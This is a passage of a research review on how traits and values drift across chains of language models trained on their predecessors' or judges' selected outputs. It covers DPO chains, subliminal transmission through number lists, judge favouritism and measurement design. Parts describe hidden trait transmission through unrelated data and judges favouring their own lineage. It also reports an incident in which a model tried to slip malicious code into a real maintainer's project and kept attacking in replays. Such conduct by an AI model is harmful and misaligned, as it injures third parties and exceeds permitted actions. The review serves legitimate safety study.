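The traits grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Each cycle after the first used 40 to 160 pairs, with chosen answers from the latest model and rejected answers from the initial model. Bliss and faith in luck grew strongly in many runs, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely changed.

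The training rule itself explains much of this growth. Let p be the current model and p₀ the initial one. At the start of each cycle, apart from a constant factor, the average DPO step moves the weights in the direction

E[∇ log p(x)], with x drawn from p, minus E[∇ log p(x)], with x drawn from p₀

The first term is zero, for the same reason as in supervised training on a model's own output. Subtracting the second term moves the weights in the direction that most quickly increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p₀ to p, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each cycle therefore begins with a step away from the initial model. If the current model differs from the initial one mainly in its installed trait, this step tends to strengthen the trait. (Roe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so the first term was not exactly zero in practice.)

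The experiment shows that continued training can move models far in the direction the experimenters' rule pushes them while their text remains readable. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although in a representative bliss run the average sentence had become very short by the fourth cycle. Because the rule caused the drift, the experiment doesn't show that values drift spontaneously.

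When each cycle restarted from the initial model, a trait grew in only one setting, with a constant learning rate and a larger dataset. Even there, the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. The formula predicts this kind of plateau for a constant push in a restarted chain.

Roe and colleagues also tried taking the rejected answers from the model two generations back instead of the initial model, and the trait still grew. This rule extends whatever change the previous generation made. In chains without an installed trait, the first change would be random, and each chain would probably keep moving in that direction. Every chain could then show a smooth trend even though the average over many chains stayed near zero.

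Two control chains would separate these effects. One would run the same preference rule without an installed trait. The other would keep the trait but draw both answers in every pair from the latest model and label them chosen or rejected at random, so that the labels would not push the model in any direction on average. Neither control would show whether real users or AI judges favour a trait, which depends on how they select training data.

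### Traits carried by unrelated data

The text in Roe and colleagues' experiments could express a trait openly. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the owl preference passed through lists of numbers instead, a phenomenon they called subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about their paper, reports that the preference also passed through code. It also notes their caution that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that more complex ones need further research.

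Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why sharing a base model matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes a small training step v that makes it prefer owls. The student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which may have nothing to do with owls. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs change when the weights change. The teacher's outputs have moved by about Jv. If the student minimises squared error, its step is proportional to JᵀJv, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's is

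v · JᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore can't point against the teacher's step, v. If v was a gradient step on a loss that measures failure to prefer owls, a small enough imitation step can't raise the student's loss on that measure. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, so the overlap between its step and v can be positive or negative.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If the teacher's step hardly changes its outputs on the chosen inputs, Jv is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing about owls. For restarted chains, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* takes the theorem to mean that some of the trait should survive each transfer from teacher to student. Whether the trait eventually disappears is still an open question.

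Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, examined how weak signals in individual examples add up as a student is trained. They scored each example by comparing its probability under a trait-inducing prompt with its probability under neutral prompts. Examples written by a teacher with the trait-inducing prompt must, on average, be at least as probable under that prompt as under the neutral ones. However, an example's score correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the change it caused in the student. When they sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a student on each, the groups' average scores correlated much more strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with the students' movement towards the trait after 200 steps. Averaging within groups raises the correlations by removing noise, but the pattern also suggests that hidden transmission depends on having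 many examples.

### Ten generations of number lists

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* extended the number-list experiment to restarted chains. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples of answers that named owls. Each copy then continued 30,000 short lists of numbers. The researchers kept only the continuations made of digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them, and repeated the procedure for ten generations. To test each model, they asked it twenty questions that called for choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also used an internal probe to measure how far the model's activity had shifted from the base model's in the direction learned by the first models in the other two chains.

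| Measure, averaged over three chains | First model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls, usual system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Answers that mention owls, empty system prompt | 80% | 1% | 0% |
| Internal probe at layer 24, relative to the first model | 100% | 75% | 57.5% |

The largest drop came at the first step, the only one where the training data changed from sentences about owls to numbers. The decay then slowed, with an average of 86% of owl answers surviving each step between generations 1 and 5 and 93% between generations 5 and 10. If ρ were constant, this percentage would have stayed the same. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait is approaching a level above zero or fading very slowly.

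These rates probably overstate transmission through the hidden channel. The researchers chose two of the three first models because an unusually large share of the models' number lists passed the filter, which gave the next generation more data. A randomly chosen first model might transmit less.

The models apparently still had the trait despite the zero under the empty system prompt. Every generation had trained with Qwen's usual system prompt, and expression of the trait apparently came to depend on it. Even without that prompt, the probe gave a positive reading on all twenty questions in all three chains. The researchers then took the average difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the base, and added it to an untreated base model's activity. The base model then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers under the empty prompt, with the three chains' results combined.

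A positive probe reading alone does not show that a model will express the trait. In one chain that never passed on the behaviour, probe readings under the usual system prompt were still 15% to 18% of the value for the chain's first model. Adding that chain's internal difference to the base model produced almost no mentions of owls. The probe is more informative when combined with this intervention.

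### The dispute over low-rank training

Many fine-tuning experiments, including these chains, don't adjust all of a model's weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its scale. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that hidden transmission in Qwen was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8, while preferences for owls, eagles and wolves passed best at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's usual prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under that prompt but in only 13% under an empty one. The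 figure for the untrained model was 9%. They concluded that the effect is a fragile product of the training method.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also saw no transmission when they trained all the weights of three different models, but they interpret the result differently. A system prompt about cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and the student learns a similar shift because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. Undoing that shift in the trained student removed more than half the trait. Training all the weights produced a weaker and less consistent shift. On this account, low-rank training strengthens a general mechanism that is otherwise usually too weak to notice.

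Low-rank training is not strictly necessary for transmission. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later transmitted a preference while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective. However, a result from a model with 160 million parameters is weak evidence of how larger models behave.

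Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the best learning rate depends on the rank, so poor tuning can look like an absence of transmission when an experiment uses one rate throughout. The paper tunes the rate separately for each rank and for training all the weights, excludes rates that leave the student incoherent, and reports results at the rate that transmits the trait most strongly. This procedure is suited to measuring how much of a trait can pass, but it will overestimate how much passes under ordinary settings.

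The dispute limits what the ten-generation owl chains can show, because they all used rank-16 adapters. If their developers had trained all the weights, the trait might have vanished at the first step. The dispute matters much less for traits that the text openly expresses, because those traits don't depend on the hidden channel.

### Paraphrases and other base models

Models can also pass on hidden preferences through ordinary sentences, which are more typical training data than lists of numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. After training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, a student whose teacher loved dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students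 whose teacher had no favourite. The increase was 11 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

The preference passed to the student even through sentences that contradicted it. When a teacher that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased insults about them, its student chose dolphins 18 points more often than a control student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults. The control student chose dolphins about as often as an untrained model, so mentions of dolphins alone did not cause the rise. These results make it harder to rule out hidden transmission by reading the data. However, the experiments used the same model as teacher and student and covered only one generation.

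Transmission between different models is possible but much weaker. Tang and colleagues tested pairs of small models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, their size or their architecture. They counted the students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The table gives this count and the median gain among those students, in percentage points of probability for the animal's name.

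| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

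Sharing initial weights helps transfer a great deal in Pythia, as the theorem suggests, though it isn't required. A new base model therefore weakens the hidden channel but doesn't always close it. Liu and colleagues likewise found substantially weaker transfer between larger models from different families.

Some of the signal in small models lies simply in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only these frequencies. The random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transmission in three versions of Pythia, and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Number frequencies don't depend on the details of a particular network, which may help explain why some preferences transfer between different models.

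### Control chains and fair comparisons

A *control chain* goes through the same procedure without the trait or force under test. For an installed trait, it begins with a neutral parent, which is an unmodified copy of the base. The control needs the same prompts, sampling temperature, filter and number of training steps as the treated chain, because any of these could change the disposition by itself. It also needs to run for as many generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* includes a neutral parent, but the chain from that parent stops after two generations. The tenth-generation results therefore have no control from the same generation, although ordinary drift toward owls is an unlikely explanation because the untreated base never mentioned them.

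The chains also need equal amounts of data after filtering. The researchers trained eight first models by the same recipe with different random seeds. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The worst model left only 444 usable examples out of 30,000. To isolate the effect of quantity, the researchers trained students on samples of 444 examples from one of the good teachers. These students mentioned owls in 3.9% of their answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all of the same teacher's examples that passed the filter. A team that ignored the difference in quantity could easily have attributed this ninefold gap to the teacher's values.

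Filtering can also make a trait appear to decay when the trait affects which examples survive. A model that strongly prefers owls may write about them instead of continuing the list. Two of the researchers' altered first models did this in most of their continuations. The filter then discards the output in which the preference is strongest. One remedy is to have every model write until a fixed number of examples has passed the filter, or to sample the same number from each model, as Cloud and colleagues did with 10,000.

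Training sets with the same number of examples can still differ in content. In one comparison, two teachers each supplied 4,467 examples. Students of one teacher mentioned owls in 15% of their answers, while a student of the other mentioned them in only 1 of 60 answers. A team should therefore fix the number of examples and also report the share that passes the filter in every generation. When the trait is safe to pass on openly, the team can also run some chains without the filter.

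Finally, a study needs several independently trained first models. If every chain descends from the same one, even a consistent trend may reflect a peculiarity of that model, as the hopelessness results suggest. Because installation can fail, the team should decide in advance which starting scores count as success and report how many models missed them. It should then measure the accepted models again with new prompts. Some will have passed by chance, and their scores will tend to fall on the second test even if the models don't change. Running four chains from each of five first models, for example, would let the team compare the variation that arises during installation with that which arises later in the chains.

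## Running chains in which a model chooses its successor's training data

Developers often have a model write several answers to each prompt, let a judge pick the best ones, and train the next model on those. If the judge slightly prefers a trait, it pushes every generation toward that trait, even if each successor copies its training data perfectly. As *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) points out, a bias that would make a single evaluation inaccurate steers a loop in the wrong direction. Researchers can estimate the size of this push before training anything, using equations that biologists developed for natural selection and animal breeding.

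### The Price equation

Suppose a model writes several answers to a prompt. Each answer has a trait score z, and the judge puts w copies of it into the training data, so w is 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a rejected one. If E means the average over the pool of answers, the average score of the training data is

E[wz] / E[w]

By the definition of covariance, E[wz] equals Cov(w, z) + E[w] × E[z]. Substituting this and subtracting the pool's average, E[z], gives the shift that selection causes:

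kept mean − pool mean = Cov(w, z) / E[w]

This is the selection part of the Price equation. Suppose six answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 for risk-seeking, with an average of 0.5. The judge keeps the answers that score 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.6, so the average shifts by 0.1. The equation gives the same result, because the covariance between w and the score is 0.033, and dividing that by the average of w, which is one third, gives 0.1.

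The equation holds regardless of why the judge selects an answer. A judge that favors short answers will increase risk-seeking if the risky answers in the pool are shorter.

The successor may not reproduce its training data exactly, so the full equation has a second term, for transmission:

change in the mean = Cov(w, z) / E[w] + (successor's mean − kept mean)

In a restarted chain, this term is usually negative when the trait is above the base model's level. Suppose the base model scores 0.20, the current model's answers average 0.40, and selection raises the average of the kept answers to 0.51. If training reproduces 80% of the gap between the kept answers and the base, the successor scores about 0.45, so incomplete copying cancels more than half of the 0.11 gain from selection.

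### Spread, agreement and intensity

Breeders use a version of the selection term that predicts the shift from quantities they can measure separately. Suppose the judge scores every answer and keeps those with the highest scores. The *spread* is the standard deviation of the trait's score among the candidates, and the *agreement* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the trait scores. The selection intensity is how far the kept answers' average judge score lies above the pool's average, in standard deviations. If the trait rises linearly with the judge's score, an answer one standard deviation higher on the judge's scale has a trait score that is higher by agreement × spread, on average. The kept answers are therefore expected to shift by

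intensity × spread × agreement

For normally distributed scores, keeping the best two of six answers gives an intensity of about 0.95. With a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.4, the expected shift is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.4, or about 0.11. The shift grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. Keeping the best of two gives an intensity of 0.56 and keeping the best of 100 gives 2.51, so fifty times as many candidates make the expected shift only about 4.5 times as large.

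We can learn little about a judge from a single pool, because choosing two answers at random from a pool of six with this spread would shift the average with a standard deviation of 0.19. When the shifts are averaged over 100 prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.019, and a push of 0.11 becomes easy to see.

Teams need to measure spread within each prompt's pool. If a model always gambles on half of the prompts and never on the other half, its answers vary a lot overall, but those within each pool are all the same, so the judge can't select for gambling. Spread also depends on how common the trait is. For a trait that an answer either shows or doesn't, with the same probability on every prompt, the spread is 0.50 when half of the answers show it, 0.30 at 10% and 0.10 at 1%. Under the same judge, a rare trait therefore grows slowly at first, faster as it becomes more common, and slowly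 again as it approaches 100%. A short experiment that starts at 1% could make a strongly biased judge look harmless.

### The *Value Dynamics* experiment

*Value Dynamics* tested these ideas on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, which the experimenter had fine-tuned to seek risk or write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, which became the round's training data. The experimenter measured the trait on separate prompts before the next round. The experimenter also varied the judge and the sources of the candidates and alternatives.

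The risk-seeking score was the share of answers that picked a risky gamble. For insecure code, the frozen base model graded, on a scale from 0 to 1, each model's answers to three questions about its own coding habits. The insecure-code score therefore measures how the models described their code, and their actual code might have changed differently.

The simplest prediction was that a model's next score would equal the average score of the answers the judge had just kept. This prediction has no parameters to fit and assumes that the transmission term is zero. For longer forecasts, the experimenter measured spread, agreement and the make-up of the pool in the first round, then applied the rule repeatedly without updating those measurements. The table gives the average absolute errors on the 0-to-1 scale.

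| Prediction | Error | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Next score, from the answers just kept | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| One round ahead, from first-round measurements | 0.100 | 0.31 |
| Four rounds ahead, from first-round measurements | 0.130 | 0.43 |
| Final score, from first-round measurements | 0.118 | 0.431 |

The one-round comparison covers 340 rounds from all stages of the runs. Most of the movement happened early, so a prediction of no change was often nearly right in later rounds. In the 367 rounds with recorded judge scores, spread times agreement explained 80% of the variance in the shift between the pool and the kept answers. That product leaves out intensity, which is close to 1 when the judge keeps two of six answers, so leaving it out makes little difference here. Leaving it out would matter a great deal for a judge that kept one answer in 100.

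The experimenter also simulated runs with random errors in measurement, selection and training. The simulated final scores had a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370 in the real runs, and 89% of the real final scores fell within the simulation's 80% ranges. This is a weaker test than the forecasts because the experimenter set the size of the simulated errors using data from the same experiment.

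Two interventions, each tried only once, support a causal reading. In one run, the candidates had become so similar that the trait stopped changing, and adding answers from the base model restored enough spread for the judge to move it again. In another, risk-seeking had risen almost to the top of the scale under a base-model judge. The experimenter replaced that judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answers, which made the agreement −1, and the trend reversed.

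The experiment covered short loops, two small models and two traits, and each training step was a brief round of supervised fine-tuning. Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement, which depends on the candidates as well as the judge. For example, a judge that rewards clear reasoning might favour risky answers in one run and cautious answers in another, depending on which the model happened to argue better. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, such changes raised the trait in some runs and lowered it in others, so a single run would have been misleading even though the selection was real.

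### Where repeated selection ends

Most theory about the long run builds on work by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a chooser sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is a fixed reward for each output. The next model then reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs exactly. When K is very large, an output's probability changes from p(x) to

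p(x) × e^r(x) / E[e^r]

The Price equation shows what happens next. Here e^r determines how often the chooser picks an output, and it can also serve as the trait. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so the average of e^r rises by Var(e^r)/E[e^r] in each generation. For smaller K, Ferbach and colleagues proved that the rise is at least

(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r) / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward available at the start. The average keeps rising until the outputs no longer differ in reward. If the first model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability, the chain converges on those outputs, in their original proportions, and everything else disappears. Small differences are enough. With large K, an output whose reward is 0.1 below the best loses about 10% of its relative frequency per generation, and after 50 generations less than 1% of that frequency is left.

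Ferbach and colleagues also trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. A second reward favoured the pictures a classifier was most confident about and was not designed to favour any class. The classes' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A judge of general quality could similarly shift a model's disposition without being designed to.

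Mixing in reference data, such as human text, limits how far the chain drifts. Ferbach and colleagues proved a bound on its distance from the reference distribution, but the bound applies only when the selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With six candidates, more than five sixths of the data would have to come from the reference. With less, the chain may still stay close to the reference, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), however, a limited amount of real data did not prevent adversarial choices from misdirecting an image generator.

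*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) adds a second chooser. A model's owner selects outputs for training, and the public then selects which of the new model's outputs to keep and share. They also assume fixed rewards and exact copying. If the outputs that the owner and the public like best overlap, only the overlap survives. If they don't overlap, they conclude that the owner decides which outputs survive and the public can only choose among those. They also prove that when the two sides disagree, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve what each side alone likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same end state from every starting point.

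The owner's advantage depends on how the choices feed back into training. If every generation trained only on outputs that had passed both choices, with many candidates each time, each round would multiply an output's probability by e raised to the sum of its two rewards. The chain would settle on the outputs with the highest combined reward, regardless of who chose first. A team with two judges in its pipeline should therefore work out the consequences for its own procedure.

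Fixed rewards are a poor assumption if the judge is the latest model in the chain. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies human users whose tastes gradually move toward what the model produces. With enough reference data, every chain reaches the same long-run outcome. Without reference data, any output can take over if it starts with a large enough share and the users' tastes are already close to it. A judge that is updated with its chain could create the same kind of lock-in, so different chains might settle on different dispositions even with the same procedure.

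*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) showed that when models train on one another's output, selecting more of one model's data according to human preferences can make that model less aligned with those preferences in the long run. This is a good reason to keep experimental chains separate unless the study is about their interaction.

### Whether judges favour their relatives

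An AI judge may prefer answers from its own lineage. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names slightly reduced the average difference, so hiding them offers little protection. The study shows that the judges' disagreements favor their own answers, but it does not establish which rankings were medically right because the physicians' review was incomplete.

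The preference also extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from every pair of families. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. A simpler measure, how much more a judge supported its own family's answers than the other families' answers, put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. Comparing judges on the same answers corrected for this and put the bias at 7.6 points for both.

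A judge may also favour models trained on its own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small "student" models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. When GPT-4o and Gemini compared their students, each gave its own student a win rate 24% to 28% above the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama.

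Some other judges also show no self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was about 3 percentage points less favourable to Qwen's feedback than other judges were. Self-preference is common among recent models but not universal, so a team should measure it for the judge it plans to use.

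Favouritism also doesn't necessarily cause a trait to drift. If one model writes all six candidates, a bonus for that model's answers applies equally to all six, so it doesn't affect the choice. Favouritism matters more in a mixed pool. Suppose half of the candidates come from the chain and average 0.6 on a trait, and half come from another model and average 0.4. A judge that takes 57% of its selections from the chain raises the average of the selected answers by only 0.014 per generation, though this could add up.

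Familiar wording could still matter within a single model's pool. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to answers from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, which suggests but doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that uses the model's own log-probability for an answer as the reward. In Ferbach and colleagues' model with many candidates, a reward of 0.25 times the log-probability would have the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.8. In the earlier two-word example, that temperature drove chains from opposite starts apart.

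### Crossing generators with judges

Researchers can separate these causes by running chains from at least two model families and pairing each with the same set of judges. The set should include a model from each family, an unrelated model, a fixed rule or human judges, and random selection. Each judge should choose the same number of answers from pools of the same size. The table shows what each comparison identifies.

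| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Random choice, over successive generations | Change from sampling and training without selection |
| A rule that favours the trait, against random choice | Whether selection can move the trait in this loop |
| An unrelated model, against random choice | The push from that model's preferences |
| Human judges, against random choice | The push from human preferences |
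| Related against unrelated judges, averaged over both families | The effect of being related to the chain |
| The latest model as judge, against the first model as judge | The effect of the judge changing along with the chain |

The random choice is the most important control. Training on all six answers instead would remove the judge but also change the amount of data. The rule that favours the trait tests whether selection can shift the trait at all. If this rule can't shift it, a flat result with an AI judge is weak evidence about the judge.

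Comparing a judge from a chain's own lineage with one unrelated judge is not enough to detect favouritism, because the two may choose differently for reasons other than lineage. Suppose a study finds the following changes, in percentage points relative to random choice.

| Judge | Qwen chains | OLMo chains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +8 | +5 |
| OLMo | +2 | +3 |

The related judge adds 6 points more than the unrelated one in the Qwen chains and 2 points less in the OLMo chains. The average of these differences, 2 points, is the effect of being related. The other 4 points in the Qwen chains come from the Qwen judge's stronger general preference for the trait.

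A team can also branch a chain after several generations, continuing some copies with the old judge and others with a random choice or an opposing judge. If the trend stops under random choice, the old judge was sustaining it. If the trend continues, the team should look for a cause in sampling or training. Some branches must keep the old judge because a trend may also stop at a natural limit. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, this test would have meant replacing the fixed labelling rule.

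Another control trains a twin model on the answers the judge ranked lowest. In the earlier restarted example, selection raised the average of the kept answers by 0.11, so the twin's data would average about 0.11 below the pool if the scores were symmetric. Because training copies the data incompletely, the main model would rise by 0.05 and the twin would fall by 0.13. Half the difference between these changes, 0.09, is the part of the selection effect that remains after training. Their average, −0.04, is the change that would have occurred without selection. The control works best over one generation, since repeated training on low-ranked answers could make the twin incoherent.

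Before each training step, the team should score every candidate for the trait, including the rejected ones, and calculate spread and agreement from the scores. It can then record a prediction before training the next model. This also makes human judges more affordable, because the team can estimate their push before running a chain by having them rank a sample of the first pools.

The grader that scores the trait should be a different model from the judge, because errors the two share can bias the predicted shift. Random grading errors raise the measured spread and lower the measured agreement, but these effects cancel when the spread and agreement are multiplied, so the prediction is still right on average. The judge's approval also cannot replace an outside measure. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), models trained on their own verdicts about maths answers raised the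 pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94 while their true accuracy stayed at 0.20.

The team should repeat these measurements in every round, since agreement can change, and have the judge score the same fixed set of answers each time. If agreement changes on the fixed set, the judge has changed, but a change only on the new candidates comes from the candidates themselves. Awuni and colleagues' judges reversed their choice in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places, so pairwise judges should see each pair in both orders.

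Similar measurements may work for preference training. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used only the dataset to predict how such training would change the values of OLMo-3-7B. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

But a measured spread of zero doesn't rule out a shift. Kim and Choi's judges sometimes shifted students' animal preferences through scores alone, and *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when a biased judge only chose among a student's number lists. In the Price equation, this kind of change belongs to the transmission term. If the successor's score repeatedly differs from the kept average in the same direction, and the random-choice chains show no such difference, the judge may be passing on something that the trait scores don't measure.

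## Measuring the same disposition in every generation

A trend along a chain means little unless every generation takes the same test. The test can change without anyone intending it, for instance when a provider updates the grader. The models can also change in ways that affect how the test works, such as by learning to recognise it. A research team should therefore fix as much of the test as it can before training the first generation, and check the rest in every generation.

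### Fixing the prompts and the grader

The team should write its test prompts before it sees any results and keep those prompts out of the training data. A model trained on answers to the test prompts may learn those answers without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

If a pilot study influences which dispositions the team follows, the main study needs new prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and looked for changes in seven dispositions. The model's tendency to turn down unneeded resources and power fell by about 18 percentage points in the pilot and by 12 with newly written questions. A smaller drop was likely the second time, because Kaplan had picked that disposition for its large change in the pilot. The pilot also shows why each disposition needs its own score, since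 the average over all seven fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

Measuring each disposition also requires several question formats and some tasks in which the model has to act. For resistance to correction, a team could ask what the model would do if an operator stopped it, and also give it a task that an operator interrupts. The two can give very different results, so a team that only asks questions can miss how the model acts. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project. They replayed the incident in simulation and edited the model's notes to indicate that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added edits, Mythos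 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every observed run, even after 16 edits.

The model should answer each prompt several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the sampling temperature just to reduce the variance, and a different temperature could also change the behaviour the team wants to measure.

The grader should be a model with downloadable weights, so that no provider can update it during the study. Kaplan used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies when it graded them twice. In a check of 60 replies, it agreed with reviewers on 96% of those that took a clear position, but an AI assistant labelled all 60 and Kaplan labelled only 20. A study of chains needs more human labels than this, and they should cover late generations as well as early ones.

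Late generations matter because a grader's errors can depend on style. Suppose a share p of a model's answers resist correction. The grader catches a resisting answer with probability a and wrongly flags a compliant one with probability b. The measured score is then

a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose a grader flags 90% of the answers that show the disposition (a = 0.9) and 10% of those that don't (b = 0.1). A true rise from 20% to 26% then appears as a rise from 26% to 30.8%. Constant errors therefore shrink a change but can't create one, which is roughly why Kaplan argues that a grader doesn't need to be more capable than the models it grades. But if later generations write more bluntly and b rises to 0.15, the score goes from 26% to 30% even though the true rate is still 20%. Testing the same model twice would not reveal this problem, because both sets of answers have the same style.

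After the last generation, the team should grade all the saved answers again in one batch, in random order and with the generation labels hidden, so that gradual changes in grading, such as a human rater becoming stricter, can't correlate with the generation number. Collecting the final set of answers from all generations on the same server also helps, because in Kaplan's experiments the scores of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

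### Signed scores and distances

To show direction, a score has to be able to move both ways. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used such a score to follow the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models during training. They compiled 550 questions that call for a value judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each saved version of a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers checked 100 of its classifications by hand. Averaging over a topic gives the model's stance distribution, v. The *drift magnitude* for a stance s between versions t and t′ is

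M = v[t′](s) − v[t](s)

The first measure is positive when the stance becomes more common and negative when it becomes rarer. The second, *drift time*, is the fraction of training that passes before the stance's probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, that probability barely changed, but its probability of taking a supportive stance rose by 0.15. Both datasets are used mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

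Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training on standard datasets caused little or no drift. That is a little too strong, since they also found a 0.27 rise in support on climate change. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides and marked the supportive one as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, raised it by 0.15. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the earlier model, left it unchanged.

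Drift magnitude is easy to apply to chains, with generations in place of training checkpoints. Drift time is less useful, because even a random series has a highest and a lowest point. Stances are also a coarse measure of values. Bhatia and colleagues point out that their method treats opposition to immigration the same whether the grounds are economic or cultural.

Other measures record only how far a model has moved. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a model's current answers with its first ones:

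GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

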